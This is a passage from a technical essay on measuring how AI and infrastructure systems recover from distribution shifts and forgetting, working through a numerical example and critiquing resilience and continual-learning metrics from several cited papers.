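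*A framework to quantitatively assess and enhance the seismic resilience of communities* (Bruneau, Chang and colleagues, 2003) combines two properties of a service struck by an earthquake: robustness, which depends on how much performance the service loses on impact, and rapidity, which is the slope of its recovery. On a graph of performance over time, the sudden drop and the gradual climb form two sides of a triangle. The triangle's area reflects both properties, because a deeper drop or a slower climb makes it larger.

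Strzoda and colleagues write this area as an integral from the start of the disruption to the end of the recovery:

area lost = ∫ [P_R(t) − P(t)] dt

The loss is the area between P_R(t), the performance the system would have had without the disruption, and P(t), its actual performance. If a hospital loses 40% of its capacity and regains it at a steady rate over ten weeks, this area is a triangle of 40 × 10 / 2 = 200 point-weeks. Engineers who study power grids use a trapezoid instead, and report its area along with how fast performance falls, how far it falls, how long it stays at its lowest level and how fast it recovers.

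Performance without the disruption is a natural reference for measuring a hospital's recovery from an earthquake, because the hospital's task is much the same afterwards. It is a less obvious choice for an AI system, because a distribution shift can make the task itself harder.

### The main measures on the example series

Let a₀ be a system's accuracy just before a shift, a_min its lowest accuracy during the shift, and a_end the accuracy at which it levels off. A tester can report the extent of recovery as the recovery level, a_end, or as a share of the earlier accuracy, a_end / a₀. Another measure, which *RESMETRIC* calls recovery ability, divides the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost:

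share regained = (a_end − a_min) / (a₀ − a_min)

Recovery time is measured from the start of the shift to the first score at or above a stated level, provided that performance then stays there. Time below the requirement counts every week in which the system falls short, including any relapse. For weekly scores, the area lost is the sum of the weekly gaps between the reference and the system's accuracy.

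| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Recovery level | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Share of earlier accuracy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Share of the loss regained | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Time to return to 80% | 1 week | 3 weeks | More than 5 weeks |
| Time below 80% | 1 week | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Area lost against a constant 90% | 30 | 64 | 124 |

The areas are in point-weeks. Under B, for example, the weekly losses of 24, 18, 12, 6, 2 and 2 points add up to 64. Software that joins the weekly scores with straight lines, as *RESMETRIC* does, gives slightly different areas (30, 63 and 118 if it starts from the week before each shift).

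The recovery time for C is censored, because observation ended five weeks after the shift arrived, when the system was still at 76%. Recording it as five weeks, or leaving C out, would make recovery look faster than it was. Averaging censored times across shifts requires special methods.

A less obvious weakness of the share regained is that a deeper fall can raise it. Under C, the system falls from 88% to 60% and recovers to 76%, regaining 16 of the 28 points it lost, or 0.57. A second system that fell from 88% to 40% and also recovered to 76% would regain 36 of 48 points, a higher share of 0.75, despite doing worse at first and no better at the end. Reporting the lowest level and the recovery level alongside the share prevents this confusion.

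Measures of speed can also mislead if they leave out the level the system has to reach. *RESMETRIC* calculates a recovery rate as 1 divided by the length of the dip, and the dip ends when performance settles, whatever the level. Counting from the week each shift arrives, the system takes two weeks to settle under A and four under both B and C, so its recovery rates are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The rates for B and C are the same, although the system settles above the requirement under B and below it under C.

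Thomas and Calvanese Strinati (2026), in *Resilience Characterization of AI-Native Wireless Receivers via Persistent Homology*, avoid this problem by setting both a level and a deadline. They study radio receivers that use neural networks, and call a receiver (ε, τ)-resilient if its error rate stays at or below ε from time τ after the shift onwards. With ε = 20% and τ = 3 weeks, the example system is resilient to A and B, as far as the record shows. With τ = 2 weeks, it is resilient only to A.

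### Deep short losses and shallow long ones

When the performance measure is accuracy, the area lost can be converted into a number of extra errors. If a system handles 1,000 inputs a week, each point-week is ten extra errors, so the 64 point-weeks lost under B are about 640 more errors than a system with a constant 90% accuracy would have made. If the number of inputs changes from week to week, the tester should weight each week's loss by that number.

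*RESMETRIC* warns that a deep, short dip can have the same area as a shallow, long one. Suppose one system's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for a week, and another's falls from 90% to 86% for ten weeks. Both lose 40 point-weeks, or 400 extra errors at 1,000 inputs a week, but only the first system fails the 80% requirement.

Whether the two losses are equally bad depends on how the system is used. An online shop that recommends the wrong shoes to 400 people probably loses about as much either way. A hospital whose staff can catch and correct 50 extra errors a week could cope with the second system but not the first. The area alone is enough only if every error does the same harm whenever it happens. Otherwise the tester should also report the lowest level and the time below the requirement.

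Dividing the area by the length of the episode gives an average loss, which makes episodes of different lengths easier to compare. But the tester has to choose what counts as the length. Under A, the average loss is 6 points over the five weeks the shift lasted, or 15 points over the two weeks in which accuracy was below 90%. Including a long stable stretch at the end of a test can make almost any loss look small, because it lowers the average.

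### Choosing the reference level

The area lost under C depends heavily on the reference used. The table gives this area in point-weeks for four references. In the requirement row, weeks at or above 80% count as zero.

| Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 90% | 30 | 64 | 124 |
| Accuracy just before the shift | 30 | 64 | 112 |
| Requirement, 80% | 10 | 24 | 64 |
| Freshly trained reference | 30 | 64 | 40 |

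Episode C is the worst against the first three references, but B is the worst against the freshly trained reference. That reference reaches only 76% under C, 14 points below 90%. Over six weeks, this gap accounts for 84 of C's 124 point-weeks, so at most 40 could come from slow adaptation. If the tester also replaces a₀ with the freshly trained reference's accuracy, the shares regained become 1.00, 0.92 and 1.00, and B is again the worst.

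Someone who pays for the system's mistakes should measure against a constant level, because a wrong answer costs as much when the data are hard as when they are easy. Someone deciding whether to improve the adaptation method should use the freshly trained reference, because a better method could not have recovered the other 84 point-weeks unless it also outperformed that reference. The accuracy just before the shift is a poor choice for a long sequence of shifts, because it falls after each incomplete recovery. This is why the shortfall for C is 112 point-weeks in the second row and 124 in the first.

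Some of the 40 point-weeks were also unavoidable, because the freshly trained reference has already learned from the new data when week 13 begins, while a deployed system can learn from them only after receiving them.

The system's loss can be judged against that of the frozen copy. Over each full shift, the gap between the frozen copy and the freshly trained reference is 100 point-weeks for A, 168 for B and 126 for C. Adaptation closed 70, 104 and 86 point-weeks of that gap, or 70%, 62% and 68%. By this measure, the system handled C nearly as well as A, even though it failed the requirement throughout C.

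### Combined scores and their hidden weights

These measures can be combined into one score to rank systems. *RESMETRIC* examines one such score, GR, which comes from Sansavini's work on critical infrastructure. GR multiplies the lowest level by the share regained and by a measure of rapidity, then divides by the average loss. Rapidity is the average slope of the recovery divided by the average slope of the fall. The average loss is the area between the curve and its level before the disruption, divided by the length of the dip.

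GR fails when performance ends higher than it began. Suppose a system starts at 80%, falls to 70%, then scores 85%, 95% and 95%. Its weekly losses are 10, −5, −15 and −15 points, which average −6.25. Dividing by this average makes GR negative, so an improvement gets a worse score than any ordinary recovery. If the later gains exactly cancelled the early loss, the average would be zero and GR would be undefined.

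The *RESMETRIC* developers solve this by adding 1 to the average loss, with performance measured on a scale from 0 to 1. This keeps the score positive but changes how much each part counts. The table gives the parts for the example series, with loss averaged over each whole shift.

| Part | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Rapidity | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Share regained | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
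| 1 / (1 + average loss) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Combined score (product) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The score for A is eight times the score for C. Rapidity contributes a factor of 3.5 to this ratio, the share regained 1.75, the lowest level 1.17 and the average loss 1.12. The average loss contributes the least, although it was three times as large under C as under A. In the original GR, which divides by the average loss itself, it contributes a factor of 3.1. The correction therefore removes the negative scores but makes the average loss almost irrelevant.

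Rapidity also depends on how often the tester measures. With weekly scores, the drop under C appears to take a week. If the tester scored the system daily and the whole drop took one day, the measured drop would be seven times as steep. Rapidity and the combined score would both be about a seventh as large, even though the system had behaved the same way.

*RESMETRIC* acknowledges that its score is implicitly weighted, because rapidity can take any value while the other parts cannot exceed 1. But the share regained can also exceed 1. It is 2.5 for the system that ends at 95%, so the score rewards the same improvement in two ways.

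With a weighted sum, readers can at least see how much each part counts. Thomas and Calvanese Strinati's index is a weighted sum of three numbers that describe changes in a receiver's learning process and its radio signals, with weights that sum to 1. It is meant to warn of trouble before errors rise, so it measures the conditions for recovery rather than recovery itself. In simulations, they used the index to trigger bursts of retraining, which cut the error rate after a shift by 80% within 200 transmitted symbols, compared with a receiver that never adapted. That comparison shows the value of retraining but not of the index, because retraining without the index might have done as well.

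A tester who needs a single ranking can weight the measures by cost, for instance by estimating what each extra error and each week of failure costs. If the tester also publishes the separate measures, readers with different costs can calculate their own rankings.

### Finding an episode in noisy data

The start and end of each episode are clear in the example series, but they are harder to identify in real scores, which fluctuate. *RESMETRIC* offers three ways of finding a dip automatically: between local peaks of performance, wherever performance is below a threshold, or between level stretches identified by fitting straight lines. In its demonstration on gas sensors, the number of dips found depended on the method. On the example series, a threshold of 80% would restrict the episodes to weeks 2, 7–9 and 13–18. The area lost against 90% would then be 20, 54 and 124 point-weeks instead of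 30, 64 and 124.

Strzoda and colleagues trained their classifiers on 365 of their 457 simulated wireless-network records and tested them on the other 92. A classifier uses the latest 20 measurements to label the newest one as normal, degraded or recovering. A filter then replaces each label with the median of the five labels centred on it, which removes isolated mistakes but delays the result by two measurements.

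A label's F1 score combines the share of its uses that are correct with the share of true cases that receive it. LightGBM, the best of the four classifiers overall, scored 99% for normal operation and 98% for degradation but only 74% for recovery. All four classifiers mislabeled recovery as degradation far more often than as normal operation, because early recovery can look like degradation.

These mistakes had little effect on the area lost, which was off by 0.4% on average. Both stages count towards the area, so confusing one with the other leaves it unchanged. The time spent in the degraded stage was off by more, 3.1% on average, because it depends on the boundary between the stages.

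Strzoda and colleagues then applied the same classifiers, without further training, to 270 simulated records of an airport in severe weather, where longer queues of aircraft meant lower performance. The queues built up gradually, and LightGBM detected the decline late. Performance was still high during the stretch it missed, so the error in the area lost averaged only 1.7%, compared with 9.6% for the ratio of actual to expected performance and 8.2% for the duration of the degraded stage. For a gradual distribution shift, the area lost is likely to be more trustworthy than a duration or an average, because it depends less on the exact start of the decline.

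Each of their records contains only one disruption, and the classifiers have no label for a system that settles at a new level, as the example system does under C. If a tester builds the sequence and knows when each shift arrives, using that date is safer than estimating it from the curve.

Even with known dates, small samples make the measures uncertain. If the tester estimates each week's accuracy from 100 labelled inputs, the standard error of the area lost is about 10 point-weeks under B and 11 under C. Measured against the freshly trained reference, B loses 24 point-weeks more than C, but the standard error of that difference is about 15, even if the reference's accuracy is known exactly, so the tester could not be confident that B was worse. The lowest weekly score also tends to understate the lowest true accuracy, as the lowest of many group scores does.

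### Recovery analysis for data streams

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, designed a test for systems that learn continuously from labelled data. They point out that a tester who replays a real stream usually does not know when it shifts or what performance is attainable afterwards. Their test runs the same learning method on three streams at once. Streams A and B each come from one unchanging distribution, and the third starts as A and gradually becomes B.

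At time t, the next example in the mixed stream comes from A with probability

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀) / w))

and otherwise from B. The midpoint of the change is t₀, and w controls how long it takes. Learning on A and B alone gives two curves that rise and then level off. The level reached on B shows what the method can achieve when it never has to unlearn A, so it has the same role as the freshly trained reference.

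Shaker and Hüllermeier define two measures. The first is the duration of the recovery, (t₂ − t₁) / T, where t₁ is when accuracy on the mixed stream falls below 95% of accuracy on A, t₂ is when it climbs back to 95% of accuracy on B, and T is the length of the stream. The second is the maximum performance loss, the largest relative gap between accuracy on the mixed stream and the lower of the two accuracies on A and B.

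The example series gives a rough illustration if the freshly trained reference supplies the unchanging curves and each new shift counts as a separate change. Recovery takes two weeks for shift A and four weeks each for B and C. The maximum loss is 22% for A, 27% for B and 21% for C. B is again the worst, because the harder data under C also lowers the baseline.

Dividing the duration by T makes the same recovery look shorter in a longer test, so the tester should also give the duration in weeks or examples. The maximum loss uses the lower of the two baselines, so it understates the shortfall when the new data are easier. If the attainable accuracy rose from 76% to 90% and a system stayed at 76%, its maximum loss would be zero, although the duration would show that it never recovered.

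They also calculate how well a learner could do in the middle of a change, when examples from distributions A and B arrive together. A model trained on A keeps its accuracy α on the share λ of examples that still come from A, and at worst gets all the others wrong. The same is true of a model trained on B, with accuracy β on the remaining share, so the better of the two models is right at least max{λα, (1 − λ)β} of the time. If both accuracies are 90%, this lower bound is only 45% at the midpoint, which is worse than guessing between two equally common classes, so a learner can stay above it and still do badly.

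A tester can build the streams from two related datasets, such as ratings of red and white wine, or from one dataset by altering its labels. Shaker and Hüllermeier swapped the labels in a mushroom dataset, which changed the question from "is this mushroom edible?" to "is it poisonous?" They shuffled the original data to remove any existing drift, and recommend repeating the test with many random shuffles and averaging the curves. The tester scores the model's prediction on each example before the model learns from it, so learning never pauses for an evaluation.

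Shaker and Hüllermeier compared six learning methods under slow, moderate and sudden change. IBLStreams, a method they developed that stores past examples and deletes outdated ones, recovered well in every experiment. An adaptive decision tree recovered on the 8,124 mushrooms after a steep drop, but not on 683 breast cancer cases or on 20,000 images of letters in 26 classes. Rebuilding a tree takes many examples, and they suspect that the breast cancer stream was too short. The tree's failures are therefore censored recovery times, since it might have recovered if the streams had been longer.

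Their design covers a single shift. To test a sequence of three shifts, a tester would need an unchanging stream for each of the four distributions.

### Power-grid software under false readings

Tjhay and colleagues tested the software that advises power-grid operators in 35 simulated episodes on a small grid, each lasting up to 28 days (8,064 five-minute steps). The trained software did not learn during the test, so it could recover only by choosing better actions.

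Three programs falsified the measurements the software received but did not change the grid. One introduced random faults, such as a reading of zero, which lasted half an hour on average. Another altered the readings by up to 10% at every step to make the software's preferred action look worse. The third had learned by trial and error which false readings did the most damage. Under the first two programs, the software usually kept more than 90% of its normal reward and ran for more than 90% of its normal time before the grid failed. Under the third, both figures fell below 30%.

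Tjhay and colleagues also measured the reward per action. It fell sharply under random faults, so the software was taking more actions to earn a similar reward. Actions on a grid often cost money, and a curve of total reward alone would not show this added cost.

Recovery was measured using the area between the reward curves with and without false readings. The degradation time runs from the first false reading to the lowest reward, and the restorative time from the lowest reward to the highest one after it. The table shows averages, with times counted in five-minute steps.

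| False readings | Degradation time | Restorative time | Area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance at each step | 479 | 527 | 47 |
| Random, 40% | 436 | 481 | 146 |
| Random, 60% | 453 | 411 | 55 |
| Random, 80% | 480 | 393 | 111 |
| Random, 100% | 431 | 405 | 78 |
| Altered at every step | 476 | 467 | 10 |
| Learned attack | 424 | 518 | 109 |

The area does not rise steadily with the chance of a fault, which suggests that 35 episodes left a lot of random variation. Tjhay and colleagues write that altering every reading led to longer degradation and restoration times than random faults did, but both times were longer with random faults at 20% than with every reading altered. The learned attack has a smaller area than random faults at 40%, even though it ended episodes far sooner. The area per 1,000 steps probably leaves out the reward lost after the grid failed.

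The restorative time is also hard to interpret because it ends at the highest later reward rather than at a fixed level. A system that regained only a tenth of its lost reward would still have a restorative time. A longer record could also lengthen the time if a slightly higher reward came later. A fixed target, such as 95% of the reward the system would earn at the same step without false readings, would make the times comparable.

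Finally, they compared the state of the grid with the state it would have had without false readings. Under the learned attack, the similarity between the two took an average of 1,057 steps to rise from its lowest point to its highest, about twice the restorative time for the reward. The size of a drop was a poor guide to how long recovery took. In one episode, the similarity recovered in about 20 steps after a large drop but needed about 200 after a smaller one.

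### Robots that repair their own controllers

In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested simulated walking robots that adapt when a sensor goes wrong. Several neural networks control each robot together, each receiving readings from a different random subset of the sensors. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it can still produce sensible movements.

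Each network outputs a movement and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The controller combines the movements, giving more weight to the confident networks, and the robot carries out the result. After every step, the controller trains each network towards the combined movement, with larger corrections for networks that contributed less. Because no correct answer is supplied, the method relies on the affected networks being less confident than the others. If they were confidently wrong, the training could spread their mistake.

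In the first test, Lemmel and colleagues added a constant error to one leg-angle sensor of a four-legged robot, which left it unable to walk. They compared controllers whose networks received data from all the sensors, or from an average of 70% or 50% of them, and ran each with and without learning for 100 episodes. Only the 70% and 50% controllers with learning returned close to their original performance, so recovery required both learning and variety among the networks.

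In the second test, they fixed another leg-angle sensor at zero after 5,000 steps. The controller whose networks received input from half the sensors recovered only "to some extent". In the third, they gradually added noise to two sensors of a different robot and measured how far it travelled before collapsing. The robot went considerably further with learning than without. Distance before collapse is a sensible measure when the disturbance keeps growing, since performance has no settled level to return to, but it does not distinguish resistance from recovery.

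Lemmel and colleagues ran the same controllers without learning, which provides the frozen copy that many evaluations lack. They did not train a new controller with the faulty sensor, so the incomplete recovery in the second test might mean that the method adapted poorly, or that a robot with no reading from that joint cannot walk any better. The first test used only three random seeds for each controller, and all three tests were simulations in which at most two sensors went wrong.

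The first two tests also gave the robot help that it might not get in real use, because the simulator returned it to a starting position before each of many episodes. A real robot that fell over might have nobody to stand it up before its next attempt. The simulator never reset the robot in the third test, so that result is closer to what a robot could achieve alone.

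## Measuring forgetting and lost ability to learn

At the end of shift C, the example system performs as well as the freshly trained reference, but it has lost 20 points on the original data. Its performance curve does not show this loss. The system may also have become worse at learning, which nobody would notice until the next shift.

Researchers in *continual learning*, the study of models that learn one task after another, have developed measures of both forgetting and lost ability to learn. Their tasks often differ by more than a distribution shift, for instance when each task brings new classes to recognise, but the measures can be applied to distribution shifts with little change.

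### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, score a model on the test sets of all T tasks each time it finishes learning one. The scores form a matrix like the example matrix, where the original data are task 1 and the three shifts are tasks 2 to 4. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i.

Two measures use the last row:

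final average accuracy = (1/T) Σ R(T, i), for i from 1 to T

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

The last row of the example matrix is 70, 75, 80 and 76, so the final average accuracy is 75.25%. Backward transfer is the average change in the old tasks' scores from just after the model learned each one to the end of training. The changes are 70 − 90 = −20 for the original data, 75 − 90 = −15 for A and 80 − 88 = −8 for B, so backward transfer is −14.3 points. A positive value would mean that later learning had improved performance on earlier data.

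Backward transfer depends on how well the model first learned each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, ordinary training gave a final average accuracy of 53% and backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, the figures were 43% and −40 points. Accuracy on a task just after learning it must therefore have risen from about 61% to about 81%, so the network trained for five passes had more accuracy to lose. Their method stores examples from old tasks and alters any update that would increase the error on them. After five passes, it reached 89% accuracy, with backward transfer of −2 points.

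The third measure, *forward transfer*, concerns tasks that the model has not yet learned:

forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], for i from 2 to T

Here b(i) is a randomly initialized network's accuracy on task i. In the example, the system's scores just before it learns A, B and C average 65.3%, so if random weights gave 10%, forward transfer would be 55.3 points. Almost all of that comes from training before deployment, since the frozen copy would get 52.3 points. To measure what the system gained from earlier shifts, the tester can use the frozen copy's scores as b(i). Forward transfer is then the system's average lead over the frozen copy, which is 3 points.

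### Forgetting and the inability to learn

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as the gap between a model's best earlier accuracy on a task and its current accuracy. After the model has learned task k, its forgetting of task j is

f(j, k) = max R(l, j) − R(k, j), for l from 1 to k − 1

In their example, accuracy on a task is 0.7 just after the model learns it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as three more tasks follow. Forgetting is 0.3, the drop from the peak of 0.8 to the final 0.5, but backward transfer is only −0.2 because it is the change from the initial 0.7. In the example matrix, every task peaks just after the system learns it, so average forgetting is 14.3 points, the same size as backward transfer.

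Measuring forgetting as the drop from the best earlier score tends to overstate it when the scores are noisy. Suppose a system's true accuracy stays at 80% and the tester measures it ten times, each time on a fresh sample of 400 inputs. The best of the first nine scores will exceed the tenth by about 3 percentage points on average, although the system has forgotten nothing.

Chaudhry and colleagues measure both forgetting and *intransigence*, which is a reference model's accuracy on the newest task minus the system's accuracy on that task. Their reference model trains on data from all tasks so far. The table instead uses the freshly trained reference, which trains only on data from the new distribution.

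| Measure | Adapting system | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 75.25% | 69.25% |
| Average forgetting (points) | 14.3 | 0 |
| Average intransigence over A, B and C (points) | 0.7 | 23 |

The frozen copy doesn't forget earlier tasks because its weights never change, but this also prevents it from learning new ones. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the same trade-off in methods that keep a model's weights close to their old values, which reduces forgetting but makes new tasks harder to learn. A low forgetting score is therefore a good result only if intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks, is also low.

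A model's test scores depend on what the tester tells it. Suppose a model learns the ten digits in five pairs. The tester can reveal which pair a test image comes from, so that the model chooses between two labels, or can withhold this and make the model choose among all ten. Random guessing scores 50% in the first case and 10% in the second. Deployed systems seldom receive such hints, so the second test is usually more realistic.

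Researchers also apply these measures to language models. *FOREVER* (2026) tests a way of scheduling the replay of old examples while a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learns a sequence of tasks from the SuperNI collection. In one test, where training could change all the model's weights, the method beat its strongest competitor by 1.1 points in overall performance and 0.9 in backward transfer. That test used only one task order, so these small margins might not hold for another.

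### The stability gap

The tester can score the model more than once per task, which adds rows to the matrix and turns each column into a learning curve. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, scored the model after every update. They found that accuracy on old tasks fell steeply when a new task began, then partly recovered while the model was still learning the new task. They call this dip, which tests at task boundaries miss, the *stability gap*.

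Their main experiments used experience replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. They measure the gap by finding the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time after the model learned it, then averaging these minimums. The table shows this average, in per cent, for different intervals between tests. Split-MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks, Split-MiniImagenet divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks, and Mini-DomainNet switches between clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

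| Updates between tests | Split-MNIST | Split-MiniImagenet | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 3.1 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

On Split-MNIST, testing accuracy every 100 updates revealed no deeper drop than testing every 1,000, and both schedules missed a drop of about 18 points. On Split-CIFAR10, which similarly divides a set of small photographs into tasks, accuracy on one task dropped to zero, but testing every 100 updates missed this in two of five runs.

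The example matrix has the same limitation. If accuracy on the original data had fallen to 30% on the first day of shift C and climbed back to 70% by the end, every entry in the matrix would be the same.

De Lange and colleagues explain the dip by looking at the gradients, which determine the direction and size of each update. When a task ends, the model has already fitted the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero and barely counteracts the first updates on the new task. It grows large enough to reverse the dip only after those updates have worsened performance on the old tasks. Replay therefore preserves old skills partly by relearning them. The dip remained even when the researchers stored every old example, and it also appeared with methods that penalise changes to important weights.

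Larger shifts make the dip deeper. When the rotation between successive sets of digits increased from 10 to 80 degrees, the final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Testing after every update takes a lot of computation. The last Split-MNIST task takes about 500 updates, so scoring all five tasks on 1,000 images each after every update requires 2.5 million predictions, compared with 5,000 for one test at the end. Smaller test sets save time but exaggerate the dip, because the lowest score is likely to be one that sampling error has lowered. On Split-MNIST, the largest fall within 100 updates was 27.8 points with 100 images per task, 21.2 with 1,000 and 20.8 with the full test sets.

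A tester who knows when a shift arrives can test after every update at first and then less often. If the timing is unknown, one option is to save copies of the model frequently and halve the interval between tests until the lowest measured score stops falling. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows the value of denser testing with a language model. In sparse tests, the low point for recently taught facts appeared to be at step 250 of later training. Denser tests placed it between steps 75 and 125, when the facts' advantage over untaught ones was only about a third of what it was at step 250.

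A brief drop in performance on old data matters only if the system still receives old data alongside new while the drop lasts, as when a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls the incoming data could cause such drops deliberately.

### Whether forgotten skills are hidden or erased

A model that stops answering old questions correctly may have lost the information, or may still hold it but fail to use it. The difference matters to engineers because brief retraining may restore correct answers if the model still holds the information, whereas replacing lost information takes data that cover all of it.

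Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They trained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

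To test whether the model had kept the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't include the test answers, so a copy could answer correctly only if it still held the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. Almost all the drop in accuracy was therefore what they call *spurious forgetting*, in which a model keeps the facts but loses the ability to apply them to the task.

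They report a similar result for safety training, but the evidence is weaker. Training LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed how it described its identity reduced its score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on refusals of ten harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%. This doesn't show whether the model recovered its earlier caution or learned to refuse from scratch. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100%.

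Zheng and colleagues also trained LLaMa-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark in sequence, including code completion and mathematical reasoning. Accuracy on some tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, then rose again during later training on other tasks. This is consistent with the skills being hidden rather than erased, but the TRACE tasks may overlap, so later tasks could have retaught some of them. The invented biographies avoid this problem. To reduce forgetting, Zheng and colleagues froze the layers nearest the input, which raised accuracy after sequential training from 11% to 44%. The other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

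Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on old data. They taught a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, two sets of facts about invented people, with each set's answers drawn from a different half of the possible answers. They then trained it only on facts about new people, with answers from the second half. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

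They explain the collapse with a simplified model of memory. Questions about different people have similar wording, so their internal representations share a common component of strength α. Training on the new facts changes the representation h of every old fact at a rate of approximately

dh/dt = −α δ

where δ is the average error gradient over the new facts. This movement is the same for every old fact. It pushes the model towards answers from the second half but leaves the differences between facts mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shared movement gets in its way, and training reverses it. Changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the slow decline.

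The explanation provides a way to measure how much knowledge is hidden. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the old facts' output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Any performance this subtraction recovers reflects hidden knowledge, and the remaining loss is closer to true forgetting.

Palit and colleagues ran a related test on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its old facts recovered after the collapse when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned answers, but not when they concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to their maker. In both cases, removing a single direction from each change in the weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. The model may therefore still store most of the old facts even when they never recover by themselves.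 Palit and colleagues caution that they studied only one such model and that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways.

Further training can eventually erode knowledge that a model no longer shows in its output. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then deleted some of the grammar's rules and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining ones. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the deleted rules. But for a long time they still internally represented a deleted rule and its permitted alternatives as equivalent, and could still interpret deleted rules in the text they were given. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

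The learning rate η, which sets the size of each update, affects the two losses differently. The time until the output changes is proportional to 1/η, and the time until the representations change is proportional to 1/η², so halving η doubles the former and quadruples the latter. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a model that had learned two languages and then trained on only one.

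### Relearning speed as a measure

Another way to detect hidden knowledge is to teach the old task again and see how long it takes. According to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021), relearning was the first formal measure of forgetting in psychology, and researchers first applied it to neural networks in 1989. If a model needs n₁ updates to reach a chosen accuracy the first time and n₂ the second, then

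savings = (n₁ − n₂) / n₁

A model that needs 1,000 updates to reach a target accuracy at first and 600 later has savings of 40%. The result depends on the target chosen and on how precisely the tester can tell when the model reaches it. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which studies how speech models relearn a forgotten language, measures accuracy every 100 steps and interpolates between the measurements on either side of the target to estimate when the model reached it.

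Savings can also come from things other than memory of the old task. If shift A returned after week 18, the example system would start at 75%, up from 70% the first time, so it could reach 90% sooner without learning any faster. It might also benefit from general practice under B and C.

Zhou's experiment controls for several such explanations. It used 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In one version of training, the model learned a fact correctly. In a control version, it saw the same names and possible answers equally often, but never the statement connecting them. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. Each fact appeared in every version across different runs, so differences between the facts could not explain the result.

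All versions of the model then trained on about 3,000 new facts before relearning the old ones. To measure progress, Zhou took the correct answer's share of the probability that the model gave to the eight possible answers and converted it to log-odds, L. The gain after u updates is L(u) − L(0), which adjusts for differences in the versions' starting L. Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and compared the versions on 192 facts reserved for the final test.

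The gain was larger for facts the model had once learned, by 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 in three runs, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. The average advantage of 0.177 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.19. Facts taught with a wrong answer had no advantage over the control (−0.002), so practice with the question alone does not seem to explain the result. In a separate comparison, relearning facts took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen.

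These facts were only partly forgotten. Before relearning began, the learned facts still led the control by about 0.4 in log-odds, more than twice the advantage in relearning. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this lead. An attempt to force more complete forgetting reduced the lead to 0.09, but only by damaging the model so badly that it answered at chance in both versions. When testers equalise starting scores, two models can therefore match because neither works any more.

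Savings may also grow when old conditions return repeatedly. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks learned a series of visual tasks and retrained on the earlier ones in every episode. Interference with the first task decreased each time, and the retraining it needed fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it. Learning the second task interfered strongly with the first, but learning later tasks did not, so a test with only two tasks would have overstated how much new tasks interfere with old ones.

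### Loss of plasticity

A system can keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this *loss of plasticity* in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, using long sequences of tasks made from MNIST and ImageNet. It occurred with many kinds of networks and training methods, including several standard techniques for stabilising learning.

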